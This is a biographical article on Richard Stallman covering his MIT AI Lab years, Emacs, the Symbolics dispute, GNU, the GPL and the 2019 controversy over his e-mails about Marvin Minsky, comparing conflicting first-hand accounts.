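# Richard Stallman: from the MIT AI Lab to GNU and the Free Software Foundation

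## From Harvard physics to the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 1970–1983

Richard Stallman (born 1953) is an American programmer who has spent most of his working life arguing that users of a program should be free to run it, read it, change it and pass it on. He wrote the text editor Emacs, announced a free operating system, GNU, in 1983, founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985 and wrote the GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel and much other software. He calls a program "free" if its users have those freedoms, whatever they paid for it, and "nonfree" or "proprietary" if they lack them. Source code matters to his argument because it is the form of a program that people write and can read. A company can keep the source to itself and ship the program only in binary form, which a computer can run but almost nobody can read. Stallman traces his views to his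 years at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Much of what outsiders know about those years comes from him, and some of the people who worked with him remember them differently.

He started programming without a computer. Stallman (1983), in *The Road to GNU*, recalled borrowing manuals from the counselors at summer camp and writing programs on paper, with no purpose except to program. He met his first real machines at the IBM New York Scientific Center while he was at high school, and in the summer of 1970 IBM hired him to write a numerical analysis program in Fortran. The job took him about two weeks, and he used the months left over to write a text editor in another language, APL. (Stallman (1986), in *RMS lecture at KTH (Sweden), 1986*, put his start at IBM in 1969, so the paid summer may not have been his first visit.)

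That autumn he entered Harvard, where he took a degree in physics in 1974. He then did one year of graduate physics at MIT before dropping it. He learned computing elsewhere. In 1971, while still a freshman according to the introduction to a 2005 *Richard Stallman Interview*, he began working at the AI Lab. He had gone there to ask for documentation of its operating system. None existed, but Russell Noftsker, an engineer and administrator who later became his opponent, hired him for the summer, and the job became permanent.

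### How the Lab worked

The Lab's main computer was a PDP-10 from Digital Equipment Corporation, and its programmers had written their own operating system for it, the Incompatible Timesharing System, or ITS. A time-sharing system serves many people at once by switching rapidly among their jobs. Most such systems protect files, so that an ordinary user cannot alter somebody else's work or the system itself. The Lab's programmers deliberately left file protection out of ITS because, as Stallman told his Stockholm audience, they thought managers mostly used it to get power over everyone else. Anyone who found a fault in a system program could fix it without asking permission.

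The hackers, as these programmers called themselves, took the same view of terminals, which were scarce. A professor who locked one in his office might return to find the door broken. Someone once showed Stallman a cart carrying a big block of iron that had been used as the battering ram.

Strangers, known as "tourists", could also use the Lab's machine. At first they walked in, and later they connected over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. The staff hoped that they would start changing the operating system. A tourist would begin with a small utility, which the regulars would look over and correct, and he might go on to add features to large programs that had been growing for ten or fifteen years. At least two staff members and one MIT professor started this way. The Lab relied on a lack of privacy to prevent vandalism. A "spy" feature let anyone watch what anyone else was doing,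 and tourists kept an eye on each other because they knew their access depended on good behaviour. If that failed, the staff cut off connections from the troublemaker's location until he lost interest. The staff also read each other's mail. A user of Macsyma, MIT's algebra program, once wrote to one of its developers for help and was horrified when somebody else answered a few hours later. Stallman saw no reason to complain, since the answer had come sooner.

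Stallman called all this anarchy and liked it so much that he called himself an anarchist, though he later added that he had never wanted to abolish the state. But Brian Harvey, who had also worked at MIT, said at the Hackers' Conference in November 1984 that at the AI Lab you had to be a star if you didn't want people to dump on you, and that he had hated it (Stewart Brand, 1985). Bruce Baumgart, an early hacker at Stanford's AI laboratory, remembered nights when somebody was changing the text editor while he was trying to finish a paper.

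In the same discussion, Harvey traced the word "hacker" to a division among MIT students between "tools", who went to class and then to the library, and "hackers", who slept all day and spent the night on hobbies such as model railroads, telephones or Chinese food. A hacker in this sense takes a hobby seriously, and the term has nothing to do with breaking into other people's computers. It is much less clear whether a hacker also has a duty to share. Mark Miller, a programmer at the conference, resented the suggestion that hackers as a group opposed intellectual property. Daniel Weinreb had worked at the Lab from 1976 to 1979, where "hacker" was a compliment. In *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* (Weinreb, 2007), he went further than Miller and called the supposed duty to write free software the "Stallman ethic". The practice of sharing at the Lab is well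 attested, but the idea that hackers had a duty to share may have been Stallman's own.

### Passwords

In 1977 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, a neighbour of the AI Lab, put passwords on its machine. According to Steven Levy's *Hackers* (1984), Stallman worked out how to decode them and sent users messages that quoted their own passwords. He suggested that they switch to the empty string, which meant just pressing the return key, and about a fifth of them did. Stallman said in Stockholm that he himself used an empty password wherever a system allowed it and his login name where it did not, and that he told everyone. He did not want security to stop someone who might need data from the machine.

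Stallman lost this fight at the Lab itself. In the early 1980s the Lab acquired a new machine, OZ, and ran Digital's commercial Twenex system on it instead of ITS. At first every member of staff had the "wheel bit", a setting that overrode all security. Then Stallman found that somebody had switched it off for nearly everyone. He knew the password of one of the few people who still had the privilege, and used it to restore the rest. When the privilege was removed a second time, that password had changed, so he brought the machine down, patched the system to stop it checking passwords, turned the bits back on and posted a message about an attempted seizure of power. But Twenex, unlike ITS, had no other safeguards against accidental damage, so its users needed the security. Tourists were logging in under his name two or three at a time, so the administrators kept deleting his account, and eventually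 he stopped restoring it.

### Dependency-directed backtracking

Most of Stallman's work at the Lab was on systems and tools that other people used for research. His one result in artificial intelligence itself came from a program for analysing electrical circuits. He wrote the program with Gerald Sussman, and they described it in a 1977 paper.

A transistor can be off, partly on (the "active" state, in which it amplifies) or fully on ("saturated"), and different equations apply in each state. An engineer who does not know the states guesses them, calculates the resulting voltages and currents, and checks whether these fit the guesses. If they do not, at least one guess was wrong, but it is hard to tell which. A circuit with *n* transistors has 3ⁿ possible combinations of states.

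Suppose a circuit has three transistors, and the program wrongly guesses that the first is off. This guess contradicts every possible state of the third transistor, whatever the state of the second. Ordinary backtracking revises the most recent guess first, so the program picks a state for the second transistor, tries all three states of the third, and fails each time. It then repeats this for the second transistor's other two states. It returns to the first transistor only after nine failed tries.

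Stallman and Sussman's program recorded the facts and guesses it used to deduce each value. When two values clashed, it could follow those records back to the guesses responsible. In the example, each clash leads back only to the first and third transistors. After three tries the program has ruled out every state of the third, so it gives up the first guess at once. The saving grows quickly with the number of irrelevant transistors in between. With five instead of one, ordinary backtracking needs 3⁶ = 729 tries, while tracing still needs three. In a circuit where every contradiction involves every transistor, tracing saves no tries and the record-keeping adds work.

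The program also saved the combinations of assumptions that had failed. If it found that the first transistor could not be off while the third was saturated, it stored that pair and never again analyzed the circuit with both assumptions, whatever it assumed about the other transistors. Later designers of programs that solve logical constraints made much use of both ideas. Stallman said in KernelTrap's *Interview with Richard Stallman* (2005) that he had come to understand circuits better himself by imitating the program.

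### Emacs

Emacs began as a set of additions to TECO, the Lab's text editor. TECO dated from the time of printing terminals. A user typed a string of cryptic commands (`5l` moved down five lines) and the editor carried them out together. Its screen-editing mode was weak. Then a user asked Stallman for a couple of keys that could each run a "macro", a stored string of TECO commands. While adding them, he found it just as easy to let people redefine every key.

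By Stallman's account, everybody then began writing their own collection of commands, borrowing from other people's and improving them, until TECO was more a language for writing editors than an editor. After about two years, Guy Steele, another programmer at the Lab, decided to combine the best of the collections into one. Brinkhoff and McJones, who maintain an archive of Emacs history, date the result to 1976. Stallman chose the name Emacs, short for "editing macros", partly because nobody at the Lab was yet using the abbreviation E.

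Many editors had macros, but in most of them a macro only replayed editing commands. Emacs had a full programming language, for which Stallman had extended TECO with features such as subroutines with long names. Nearly all the built-in commands were programs in that language and had the same status as programs users wrote. A user who disliked how a command worked could therefore replace it, without stopping the editor or asking anyone, and give the new version to a friend. Stallman thought no company would have made such an editor, because he believed companies assume that users will break anything users control.

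Stallman gave Emacs to anyone who wanted it, on condition that they send back all the improvements they made, and called the arrangement the "Emacs commune". In *My Lisp Experiences and the Development of GNU Emacs*, Stallman (2002) said that nobody had ever tried to enforce the condition and that, as far as he knew, people complied.

The participants have publicly contradicted each other about who wrote the first version of Emacs. Stallman says that Steele designed the command set, that the two of them started the programming together, and that Steele drifted away from the work after one long session. Weinreb credited Steele and David Moon with creating and designing Emacs, and wrote that Stallman took over its maintenance once it was working and established at the Lab. Moon, commenting under Weinreb's post, agreed with all of this as far as he could remember, but added in fairness that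 Stallman had "greatly improved Emacs" after he "liberated" it from Steele and Moon. Stallman replied through a correspondent that Moon had never been involved.

Steele gave two answers in 2007. In August he looked at his notes and agreed with Stallman. He later went through his paper copies of the Lab's e-mail from the end of 1976 and revised his account in *GLS in 2007 about the earliest EMACS development* (Steele, 2007). On 23 October 1976 Stallman had written to him about progress on the editor, then named "?". Six days later Steele was still writing code for it, which in his view disproved the "pretty myth" of an overnight handover. By the end of the month he thought of Stallman as the principal programmer. Moon set up the mailing list on 11 November and three days later announced a batch of new commands, apparently his own work. The program first ran on its own under the name EMACS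 on 16 November. Steele concluded that Stallman had help with the programming for about seven weeks, from Moon and others, but still deserved at least 99% of the credit for what Emacs became.

So Stallman was wrong about Moon. Weinreb's account is not much more accurate, since Stallman was already heavily involved in the code before the editor had its name. But the surviving letters start on 23 October, and Weinreb regretted that there were none from the week before, so accounts of the first days still depend on memory.

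### Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated

In the 1970s programmers at the Lab also built the Lisp machine, a single-user computer with special hardware for running Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers. By the end of the decade outsiders wanted to buy one. Richard Greenblatt, its inventor, planned a company run by hackers, without outside investors. A customer would pay in advance for the first few machines, and the profit on those would buy parts for the next. His staff would keep working part time at the Lab. The rest of the group doubted both the plan and Greenblatt's ability as a manager. He brought in Noftsker, who had business experience, but Noftsker and most of the others formed Symbolics without him, using investors' money. Greenblatt went ahead with a smaller firm, Lisp Machines Incorporated (LMI). Stallman joined neither company, because even Greenblatt was willing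 to keep some application programs proprietary.

For about a year the two companies and the Lab shared one operating system. On 16 March 1982, Symbolics announced that the Lab could keep using Symbolics' improvements but could no longer add them to the MIT version, which LMI also drew on. Work the Lab did on the Symbolics version would now help only Symbolics, while work on the MIT version would go to both companies. Stallman stayed with the MIT version and spent most of two years writing his own equivalent of each feature that Symbolics added. In 1983 he described letting Symbolics design a feature, then reading the documentation and writing something mostly compatible. He said openly that he was punishing Symbolics for destroying the Lab.

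Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, thought nearly all of this was wrong. Stallman had written that Symbolics took "everyone at MIT not welded down". Weinreb counted four full-time people and one half-time from the AI Lab, and said the same people would have left if there had been only one company. The two claims differ less than they seem to, because five people could be most of a small group of system programmers, and Stallman was also counting those who went with Greenblatt. Moon thought that others had followed later, and wondered whether the cause was "Symbolics pull or Stallman push". Weinreb could not remember any. He also defended hiring people full time, which Stallman blamed for emptying the building. Two of the founders had seen earlier spin-offs exploit MIT's facilities, and they wanted a clean break.

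On the ultimatum, Weinreb replied that the terms came from the MIT licence, that LMI had signed the same one, and that LMI kept its own changes proprietary too. Stallman conceded in the 2002 speech that the contract obliged both companies to let MIT use their changes but did not say that MIT could put them into the shared system. In a later footnote he added that the first year's sharing had been voluntary. So Symbolics was within its rights. Weinreb's stronger claim, that Symbolics was contractually bound not to give the code away, is harder to reconcile with a year in which, by Stallman's account, everyone did. They still disagreed about whether a company does wrong when it stops giving away something it never promised to give. Stallman considered it an attempt to kill a smaller rival, while Weinreb found it unsurprising.

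Weinreb also accused Stallman of reading Symbolics source code while denying it, and said that "we caught him doing it several times." Stallman says that he did read the code at first, and was entitled to because it was available at MIT. To avoid copying it, he says, he had to solve each problem differently, and after a while he found it easier not to look. Weinreb accused him of copying designs but did not point to any copied code.

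Stallman and Weinreb disagree most about how much Stallman's work achieved. Stallman believed that he alone had kept LMI alive. According to Weinreb, he matched only small improvements, such as editor commands and utilities, and never touched large projects such as a new file system and the software for Symbolics' next machine. Weinreb said that most of the work on the small features had gone into designing them, which Stallman did not have to do. He added that Symbolics rarely competed with LMI for a sale and never noticed any effect from Stallman's work. Stallman says that Symbolics once complained to MIT that he had cost it a million dollars. Such a complaint would mean that Symbolics had noticed, but Stallman is the only source for it. The most neutral witness is David Chapman, who was at the Lab at the time, had friends in both companies and never worked for either. He called Weinreb's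 account accurate, though he thought Stallman was right that outside investors end up in control.

### The printer

Stallman often begins his speeches with a smaller incident, which Stallman (2001) told at length in *Free Software*. Xerox had given the Lab one of the first laser printers, a converted office copier that was fast but jammed constantly. Nobody noticed the jams, because the people waiting for their pages were at terminals elsewhere. The Lab had solved this problem on an earlier printer by changing the software to send a message to everyone with a job in the queue, but Xerox had supplied the new printer's program only in binary form. Stallman heard that a man at Carnegie Mellon University had the source code, and on a visit there he asked for a copy. The man said he had promised not to give him one. Stallman walked out, too angry to answer. He said this was his first encounter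 with a nondisclosure agreement, and that he was its victim. He resolved never to sign one for software or similar technical information.

Williams (2002) tried to check the story, which his biography *Free as in Freedom* places around 1980. Stallman could not remember the man's name or the time of year. Brian Reid, who had been a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, thought it must have been Robert Sproull, the main author of the printer software, who had moved to Carnegie Mellon from Xerox. Sproull wrote that he had "absolutely no recollection of the incident". Reid's evidence makes the setting plausible, since the code existed and Xerox had commercial reasons to guard it, but Stallman is the only source for the conversation itself.

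Oddly, given how important the printer story later became, Stallman left it out of the memoir he wrote in 1983, just after announcing GNU. The memoir mentions a laser printer only because he had renamed it "Kafka" to amuse his colleagues. He blamed the Lisp machine companies for destroying his community and presented GNU as a way to rebuild it. He did not mention the printer in July 1986 either, when Betz and Edwards (1986), in *GNU's Not Unix*, asked him for *BYTE* magazine about his reasons for the project.

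The earliest telling of the Xerox printer story traced so far is a short one in Stallman's Stockholm lecture of 30 October 1986. He used the printer as one example of the waste that follows when users cannot change a program, and did not mention a visit to Carnegie Mellon or a broken-off conversation. Elsewhere in the lecture he said that people had refused him copies of "something" because of secrecy agreements, and that this had made him angry. His complaint about Carnegie Mellon was that someone there had developed Scribe, a text-formatting program, and then sold it to a company. He gave many talks that nobody transcribed, so an earlier and fuller version may well exist.

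This counts against the popular version, that the printer led to GNU, which the KernelTrap interviewer put to Stallman in 2005 as a well-known fact. It doesn't show that he made up the refusal, since a man feuding with Symbolics would naturally write about Symbolics. Stallman himself claimed less in 2001. He said the end of the Lab's community forced him to choose what to do next, and the easy choice was to take a job writing proprietary software and sign whatever the employer asked. He could not bring himself to do that, he said, because of the printer.

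## The GNU Project, the Free Software Foundation and the General Public License

Stallman announced his alternative on the discussion network Usenet on 27 September 1983. In *Initial Announcement* (1983), he promised to start writing a complete Unix-compatible operating system that Thanksgiving and to give it away to everyone who could use it. He called it GNU, for "Gnu's Not Unix". It would begin with a kernel (the core program that manages other programs' use of the computer's memory, processor and devices), an editor, a C compiler and whatever else people needed to write and run C programs. A spreadsheet, a game called Empire and "hundreds of other things" would follow. He asked manufacturers for money and machines, preferably machines that could run in a residential area without elaborate cooling.

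Stallman wrote in *The GNU Manifesto* that Unix, AT&T's proprietary system, was not ideal but "not too bad". He copied it for practical reasons. ITS was written in assembly language for the PDP-10, so nearly all its programs became obsolete when Digital discontinued that line. A system like Unix could be moved from one kind of machine to another, and Unix users could switch to it easily. Compatibility also made it easier to organize volunteers. Unix consists of hundreds of separately documented utilities, so a volunteer could write a replacement for one without consulting anyone else, and it should still work with the rest. He thought the kernel, however, would need a small group working closely together.

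Stallman started work on GNU in January 1984, when he quit his job at MIT. LinuxDevices' *GNU founder comments on 20 years of “Free” software* (2004) dates the decision to January 5. In *The GNU Project*, Stallman explained that if he had stayed on the staff, MIT could have claimed to own his work and even turned it into a proprietary product. Patrick Winston, the head of the AI Lab, let him keep using the lab's facilities after he quit.

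### The four freedoms

Stallman later called the wording of his announcement careless. By "give it away free" he had meant that nobody would have to pay for permission to use GNU, but people took him to mean that copies should cost nothing. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* now defines a free program as one whose users have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
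- Freedom 1: to study the program and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute their modified versions, which also requires the source code.

A program that costs nothing can still fail this test, and so does any program whose licence bans commercial use or sale.

Much of the software was written before this definition. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU's Bulletin, vol. 1 no. 7* (June 1989) named only two freedoms, to copy a program and to change it. Around 1990 there were three, numbered from one. Stallman and his colleagues then noticed that they had left out the freedom to run the program, and they numbered it zero because they thought it more basic than the others.

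### The Manifesto, the foundation and the programs

Stallman made his case at greater length in March 1985, when *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed *The GNU Manifesto*. Much of it answers objections, including the worry that programmers would starve. He expected them to earn less, but did not think it unjust for them to earn what sales clerks did. They could sell teaching and support, or manufacturers could pay them to adapt GNU to new computers. He also proposed a software tax, a percentage of the price of every computer, which a public agency would spend on development. Buyers who donated to a project they chose could deduct the donation from the tax.

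Stallman cited the AI Lab as evidence that good programmers would work for less. But he admitted that most of the Lab's programmers had left when companies offered them a lot of money for the same work, and replied that low-paying organizations need not do badly "if the high-paying ones are banned". So the Lab is good evidence for his view only if there is no proprietary software, which was not the case in 1985.

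Stallman had no job, and sold tapes of his new Emacs for $150. In October 1985 he and some friends founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), a tax-exempt charity, to raise money for GNU. The FSF took over the tape business, and Stallman made his living from teaching and from adapting his compiler to new machines. The foundation earned most of its early income from sales of software and manuals, and used it to pay programmers to write parts of GNU that volunteers had not supplied. Roland McGrath developed the C library, the standard routines that programs use to communicate with the kernel. Brian Fox wrote the shell, Bash, which reads the user's typed commands.

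Stallman wrote GNU Emacs, the C compiler GCC, the debugger GDB and Make, a tool for building programs from source files. He had hoped to avoid writing a compiler. He asked to use the Free University Compiler Kit, and its author replied that the university was free but the compiler was not. He then tried Pastel, a compiler from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and added a front end (the part that reads a particular language) for C. But Pastel held an entire program in memory, and needed many megabytes of stack space on a system that allowed 64 kilobytes. He put the compiler aside, began GNU Emacs in September 1984, and later wrote GCC from scratch, reusing only the C front end he had written for Pastel.

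In 1990 Stallman received a MacArthur fellowship. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave him its Grace Murray Hopper Award that same year for the original Emacs, and its Software System Award in 2015 for GCC.

### Copyleft

According to *The GNU General Public License* (Williams and Stallman, 2010), Stallman needed a licence by spring 1985 because people wanted copies of GNU Emacs. He could have put the program in the public domain, but any company could then have made a proprietary version, so he used copyright to prevent that.

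The author of a program owns the copyright automatically, and nobody else may copy, change or distribute the program without permission. An author who uses the GNU General Public License (GPL) gives everyone that permission, provided that anyone who distributes the program, changed or unchanged, does so under the same licence and makes the source code available. Anyone who breaks these conditions loses that permission, so further distribution is copyright infringement and the author can sue. Stallman called the method "copyleft", a word he took from an envelope on which a friend, Don Hopkins, had written "Copyleft—all rights reversed."

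A "permissive" licence lets people use, change and share a program, and also make their own versions proprietary. This happened to the X Window System, which MIT developed for displaying windows on a screen. Computer manufacturers adapted X to their machines and shipped it in binary form, under the same nondisclosure agreements as their versions of Unix. Their changes were small compared with X as a whole, and anyone could get a free version from MIT, but most people who used X had a proprietary one. The developers of X had expected this and were content with it because they wanted as many users as possible.

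If the X Window System had been under the GPL, a manufacturer could have made the same changes and charged the same price, but every customer could have had the source code and passed it on. The manufacturer might also have refused to use X. In his essay *Copyleft*, Stallman gave examples of companies accepting the terms. MCC, an industry consortium that normally kept its work proprietary, wrote a C++ front end for GCC and released it as free software because it could not legally release it any other way. A developer who had used Readline, GNU's command-line editing library, in a nonfree program put the whole program under the GPL after Stallman objected. These examples show that copyleft can bring in code, but Stallman had no comparable list of companies that stayed away.

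### Private changes, linking and servers

The GPL does not require users to send back every improvement, as the old Emacs commune had asked them to do. Stallman (2001) confirmed to a correspondent that somebody who modifies a GPL program for personal use and never distributes it can keep the changes private.

Steve Jobs's company NeXT tried to find a way around the licence. It had a front end that let GCC compile Objective-C, and wanted to ship it as object files, which are compiled pieces of a program without the source, for customers to link to GCC themselves. Stallman (1993) later recalled in *GPL ramifications and purpose* that Jobs had asked him whether this was legal. Stallman could see no basis for objecting, but he realized it would be bad for GNU and said he would ask his lawyer. The lawyer's basis for objecting was that the files were meant to be linked with GCC, so shipping them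 amounted to distributing a larger program that included GCC. NeXT gave in and released the front end as free software.

This argument is weaker than its success suggests. The licence lets customers combine anything with GCC in private, so NeXT would have broken it only if its files and the customer's GCC counted as one program delivered in two parts. NeXT gave in before a court could decide whether they did. Stallman doubted that Jobs would have listened if told that the plan was legal but asked not to go ahead with it.

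Stallman also refused to give GCC interfaces that would have made it easier to attach nonfree tools. Some toolmakers who wanted those interfaces turned to LLVM, a rival collection of compiler components under a permissive licence. Apple, which had bought NeXT, became one of LLVM's main backers. Stallman (2014) accepted on a GNU mailing list that his policy had helped LLVM get started, but he still called the policy a success because the alternative would have allowed nonfree extensions immediately.

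The GPL leaves a larger gap for software run on servers. A company that modifies a GPL program and lets the public use it through a website need not release its changes, because it has not distributed the program. In 2007 the FSF published a separate licence, the GNU Affero General Public License, for authors who object to this. It requires anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those people the source. Users still do not control the copy on the server, a problem Stallman took up later.

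### The versions of 1989, 1991 and 2007

At first each GNU program had its own licence that named the program. The Emacs and GCC licences were identical except for the name, and Stallman (2006) joked in *Transcript of Richard Stallman at the 2nd international GPLv3 conference* that they were isomorphic rather than the same licence. In version 1 of the GPL, published in 1989, he removed the program names so that any programmer could use the licence. He also advised authors to release their work under the current version "or any later version", so that improvements to the licence would apply to older programs.

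The main change in version 2 of the GPL (1991) was a clause about patents. It says that anyone who cannot pass on a program with all its freedoms intact may not distribute it at all. Without this clause, a patent holder could threaten to sue everyone who distributes a GPL program unless they pay for a licence, and the program would no longer be free in practice. Under version 2, the patent holder can still stop distribution but can no longer make money by charging distributors for a licence.

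Version 3 of the GPL (2007) was partly a response to the TiVo, a television recorder that ran GNU software and Linux. Its owners could get the source code and change it, but the machine would not run the changed version. Stallman thought TiVo was probably complying with version 2. A defender of the company, quoted in TechRadar's *Stallman*, said that TiVo had asked for and received the FSF's approval beforehand.

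The 2006 draft required the maker of such a device to hand over whatever key the owner needed to run modified software. In the final text, this requirement covers only consumer products and exempts devices whose software nobody, including the maker, can replace. Version 3 also has an explicit patent licence from those who contribute code, and terms that make it easier to combine GPL programs with software under some other free licences. Linus Torvalds, who wrote the Linux kernel, thought a software licence should not control hardware design, and Linux stayed on version 2.

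### The missing kernel

By 1990 the only major part GNU lacked was a kernel. According to the GNU Project's history of the search, the FSF started to adapt TRIX, a kernel from MIT, in 1986, and by mid-1987 it was negotiating with Carnegie Mellon University about another, Mach. In January 1990 the FSF reported in its newsletter that nobody was working on a kernel because it still hoped to use Mach. A year later Carnegie Mellon's lawyers were still deciding whether to release Mach on suitable terms.

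Mach is a microkernel. It manages memory, running programs and the messages between them, and leaves jobs such as file storage and networking to separate programs called servers. GNU's set of servers is the Hurd. Stallman expected this design to save time, because Mach already worked and programmers could debug the servers like ordinary programs. But making such debugging possible took a long time, and servers that did several things at once while exchanging messages were very hard to debug. The Hurd first booted in April 1994, and version 0.1 appeared in September 1996.

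Thomas Bushnell, its main developer, had opposed the choice of Mach. He told Salus (2005), in *The Daemon, the GNU and the Penguin*, that he had wanted to build a kernel from Berkeley's version of Unix, which he knew well, and that this would have "succeeded splendidly". He may be right about the engineering, but AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued over the Berkeley code in 1992, and a GNU kernel based on it could have been drawn into the dispute. Stallman has accepted responsibility for choosing Mach. He also thought that GNU's early success had delayed the system by several years, because its programmers improved popular programs instead of writing the missing ones.

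Volunteers still work on the Hurd. Debian (2025) announced a new release for it, though not as an official Debian release. Thibault (2026), in *Updates on GNU/Hurd progress*, called it "almost there" and reported that about 75% of Debian's packages build on it. The figure was 66% in 2009.

Meanwhile, Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, had released Linux in 1991. His first licence forbade anyone to distribute it for money, which made Linux nonfree by Stallman's definition. After a couple of requests, Torvalds proposed in *Release Notes for Linux v0.12* (1992) to move Linux to the GNU copyleft on 1 February if the other contributors agreed. Version 0.95, released on 7 March, used the GNU terms. Programmers could now combine Linux with GNU to get a complete free operating system.

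Stallman did not drop the Hurd. He had heard that Linux would be hard to move to other kinds of computer, and he explained on the GNU Project's website that the FSF did not want to throw away "years of work" begun in 1990. This is hard to reconcile with the newsletters if he decided in early 1992. In January 1991 the FSF was still saying that it would "probably start work" if it got Mach, so by early 1992 the Hurd was at most about a year old. His explanation is more plausible if he was also counting the years of waiting, or if he decided later.

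### "Linux" or "GNU/Linux"

Most people call the combined system Linux. Stallman asks them to say "GNU/Linux", because GNU set out to build a whole operating system years before Torvalds began and wrote more of it than any other project. He thinks the shorter name gives Torvalds credit for GNU's work.

A writer in ACM Queue compared GNU's compiler and related programs to hammers and saws, which do not give their names to the house they build. This is fair for the compiler, but the C library and the shell are parts of the finished system. A better objection is that the system also contains a great deal from other projects, including the X Window System. Stallman answers that no name could list every contributor, so the name should come from the project that started the system, with "Linux" added for one especially important contribution. His claim to credit is reasonable, but it does not oblige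 anyone to use the longer name, and most people never have.

### The break with "open source"

In January 1998 the browser company Netscape announced that it would release its source code. Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about hacker culture, saw a chance to win over other businesses, and the next month he and several allies began to promote the term "open source". Raymond complained that the term "free software" confused people about price and made executives nervous. He thought that moral arguments put off people who might otherwise join, and that good programs, including Stallman's, were much more persuasive.

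Stallman agreed that "free" was ambiguous, but he objected that people who chose free software only because it worked well would give it up when something nonfree worked better. A recent example was KDE, a free desktop that had depended since 1996 on Qt, a nonfree library. Some companies selling GNU/Linux included both, and users who cared only about convenience had no reason to complain. GNU backed a free desktop, GNOME, and a replacement for Qt called Harmony. Qt's owners announced a freer licence in November 1998 and adopted the GPL in 2000. Stallman thought the pressure had helped, but said he could not be sure.

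Raymond was right that businesses would come. By 2005, as Salus noted, Linux had millions of users and the support of IBM. Stallman complained that most new users never heard why GNU existed, and that the term "open source" made this worse. In 2001 Microsoft attacked the GPL as an "open source" licence, and much of the press repeated the description. Stallman told an audience that he felt like an author lucky enough to have his book banned, except that the articles about it named the wrong author.

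## The 2019 resignations and the 2021 return to the FSF board

By 2019 Stallman had been the unpaid president of the FSF for 34 years. He was also an unpaid visiting scientist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), which MIT formed by merging the AI Lab with the Laboratory for Computer Science. In September 2019 he resigned from both posts, five days after an e-mail he wrote about Marvin Minsky reached someone outside the lab.

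Minsky, a co-founder of the AI Lab, had died in January 2016. In August 2019 a court unsealed a deposition by Virginia Giuffre, whom the financier Jeffrey Epstein had trafficked while she was a minor. Vaughn (2019) reported in *After Saying Sex with Minors Is Not Always Sexual Assault* that she named Minsky among the men she had been told to have sex with. She testified four months after Minsky died, so he never had a chance to answer. MIT had also taken money from Epstein, and its Media Lab director, Joi Ito, had just resigned for concealing some of it. Students called a protest for Friday 13 September.

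### The e-mails about Minsky

The announcement of the protest described Minsky as "accused of assaulting one of Epstein's victims". Stallman objected to the word "assaulting" on a CSAIL mailing list. He was willing to presume that Minsky had had sex with her, and saw no reason to disbelieve it. But he argued that the word suggests force or violence, and that the news article cited in the announcement reported only sex. He thought that "the most plausible scenario is that she presented herself to him as entirely willing." He added that if Epstein was coercing her, Epstein would have had every reason to make her hide it from most of his associates. Stallman concluded that nobody should use the term "sexual assault" in an accusation, because he considered it so vague that people imagine something much worse than what the accused did.

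Stallman was arguing that Minsky may not have known about the coercion. He did not say that Giuffre was willing, and he wrote in the same thread that Epstein had coerced and harmed her. He did not defend Epstein either, and had written on his website on 11 August that he believed the accusations of trafficking and rape and that Epstein deserved prison. Nicholson (2019), in *No, Stallman isn't "nuts" nor does he deserve less freedom of speech*, copied this note and several later ones to an FSF discussion list.

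Stallman's argument is weaker than he thought. What Minsky knew affects how far he was to blame, but it does not settle how to describe what happened to Giuffre, who by Stallman's own account was under coercion. A student objected that she had been 17, which made it rape under the law of the Virgin Islands. Stallman replied that it was "morally absurd" to define rape by the country or by whether the victim was 17 or 18. This moral objection did not answer the student's legal point. If the student was right about the law, Giuffre's apparent willingness would make no difference. Stallman had also called Epstein's victims a "harem".

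Another person on the thread warned that the messages would end up in the press and look like "grasping at straws to defend our friends".

### What the first reports got wrong

Selam Gano, a mechanical engineer and MIT graduate, received Stallman's first e-mail from a friend in CSAIL on 11 September. By the next evening she had published a post, *Remove Richard Stallman* (Selam G., 2019). She quoted the e-mail at length, but told her readers he had said that "an enslaved child could, somehow, be 'entirely willing'". On 13 September she leaked the whole thread to Vice, which published it the same day. Ongweso wrote in the accompanying article, *Famed Computer Scientist Richard Stallman Described Epstein Victims As ‘Entirely Willing’*, that Stallman thought Epstein's victims were willing while Epstein was trafficking them. Stallman had written about one woman and how she would have appeared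 to Minsky.

The Daily Beast went further and at first ran its story under a headline that said Stallman "Defends Epstein". Greenspun (2019) recorded that headline and called it a malicious misrepresentation. The later headline, on The Daily Beast's *MIT Scientist Defends Marvin Minsky*, named Minsky instead and restored the words "presented herself". Lord (2019), in *Is Stallman nuts?*, compared Gano's and Ongweso's versions with the e-mail and found both untrue. By 17 September, Montana Public Radio (2019) was quoting the disputed sentence accurately, but in March 2021 Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing system Drupal, repeated the error, writing that Stallman had called Epstein's victims "entirely willing" (Buytaert, in *The Free Software Foundation*).

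Correcting the quotation addresses only part of Gano's complaint. She also objected that a visiting scientist at MIT had sent these opinions to a list that included undergraduates, some of them probably 17 or 18 themselves. She later said that she had hardly known who Stallman was, and that he was "just the last straw" after years of hearing how MIT treated women.

### The older writings and the resignations

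Gano's post also quoted things Stallman had written on his website years before, and these quotations are accurate. In 2006 he wrote that he was sceptical that "voluntary" pedophilia harms children. WP Tavern's *GPL Author Richard Stallman Resigns from Free Software Foundation* quoted this, along with his demand for an end to the censorship of "child pornography". According to TechCrunch, the Daily Beast had found such posts spread over 15 years. On the forum of Trisquel, a GNU/Linux distribution, a defender of Stallman who disagreed with the 2006 view acknowledged that he had repeated something like it, within limits, in January 2013.

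On 14 September Stallman retracted that view. He wrote that "many years ago" he had seen nothing wrong with sex between an adult and a child who accepted it, but that personal conversations in recent years had taught him how it can harm the child psychologically, and he now thought adults should not do it. He did not mention child pornography laws in that note. The conversations probably happened, since Bradley Kühn, a former FSF executive director who was then on its board, had been arguing with him about sexual ethics for about two years. But Kühn (2019), in *On the Controversial Events Regarding the Free Software Foundation*, remembered that Stallman generally responded by posting more, and that his statements had been getting worse. The retraction came two days after Gano's post, so it is hard to tell how much earlier he had changed his mind.

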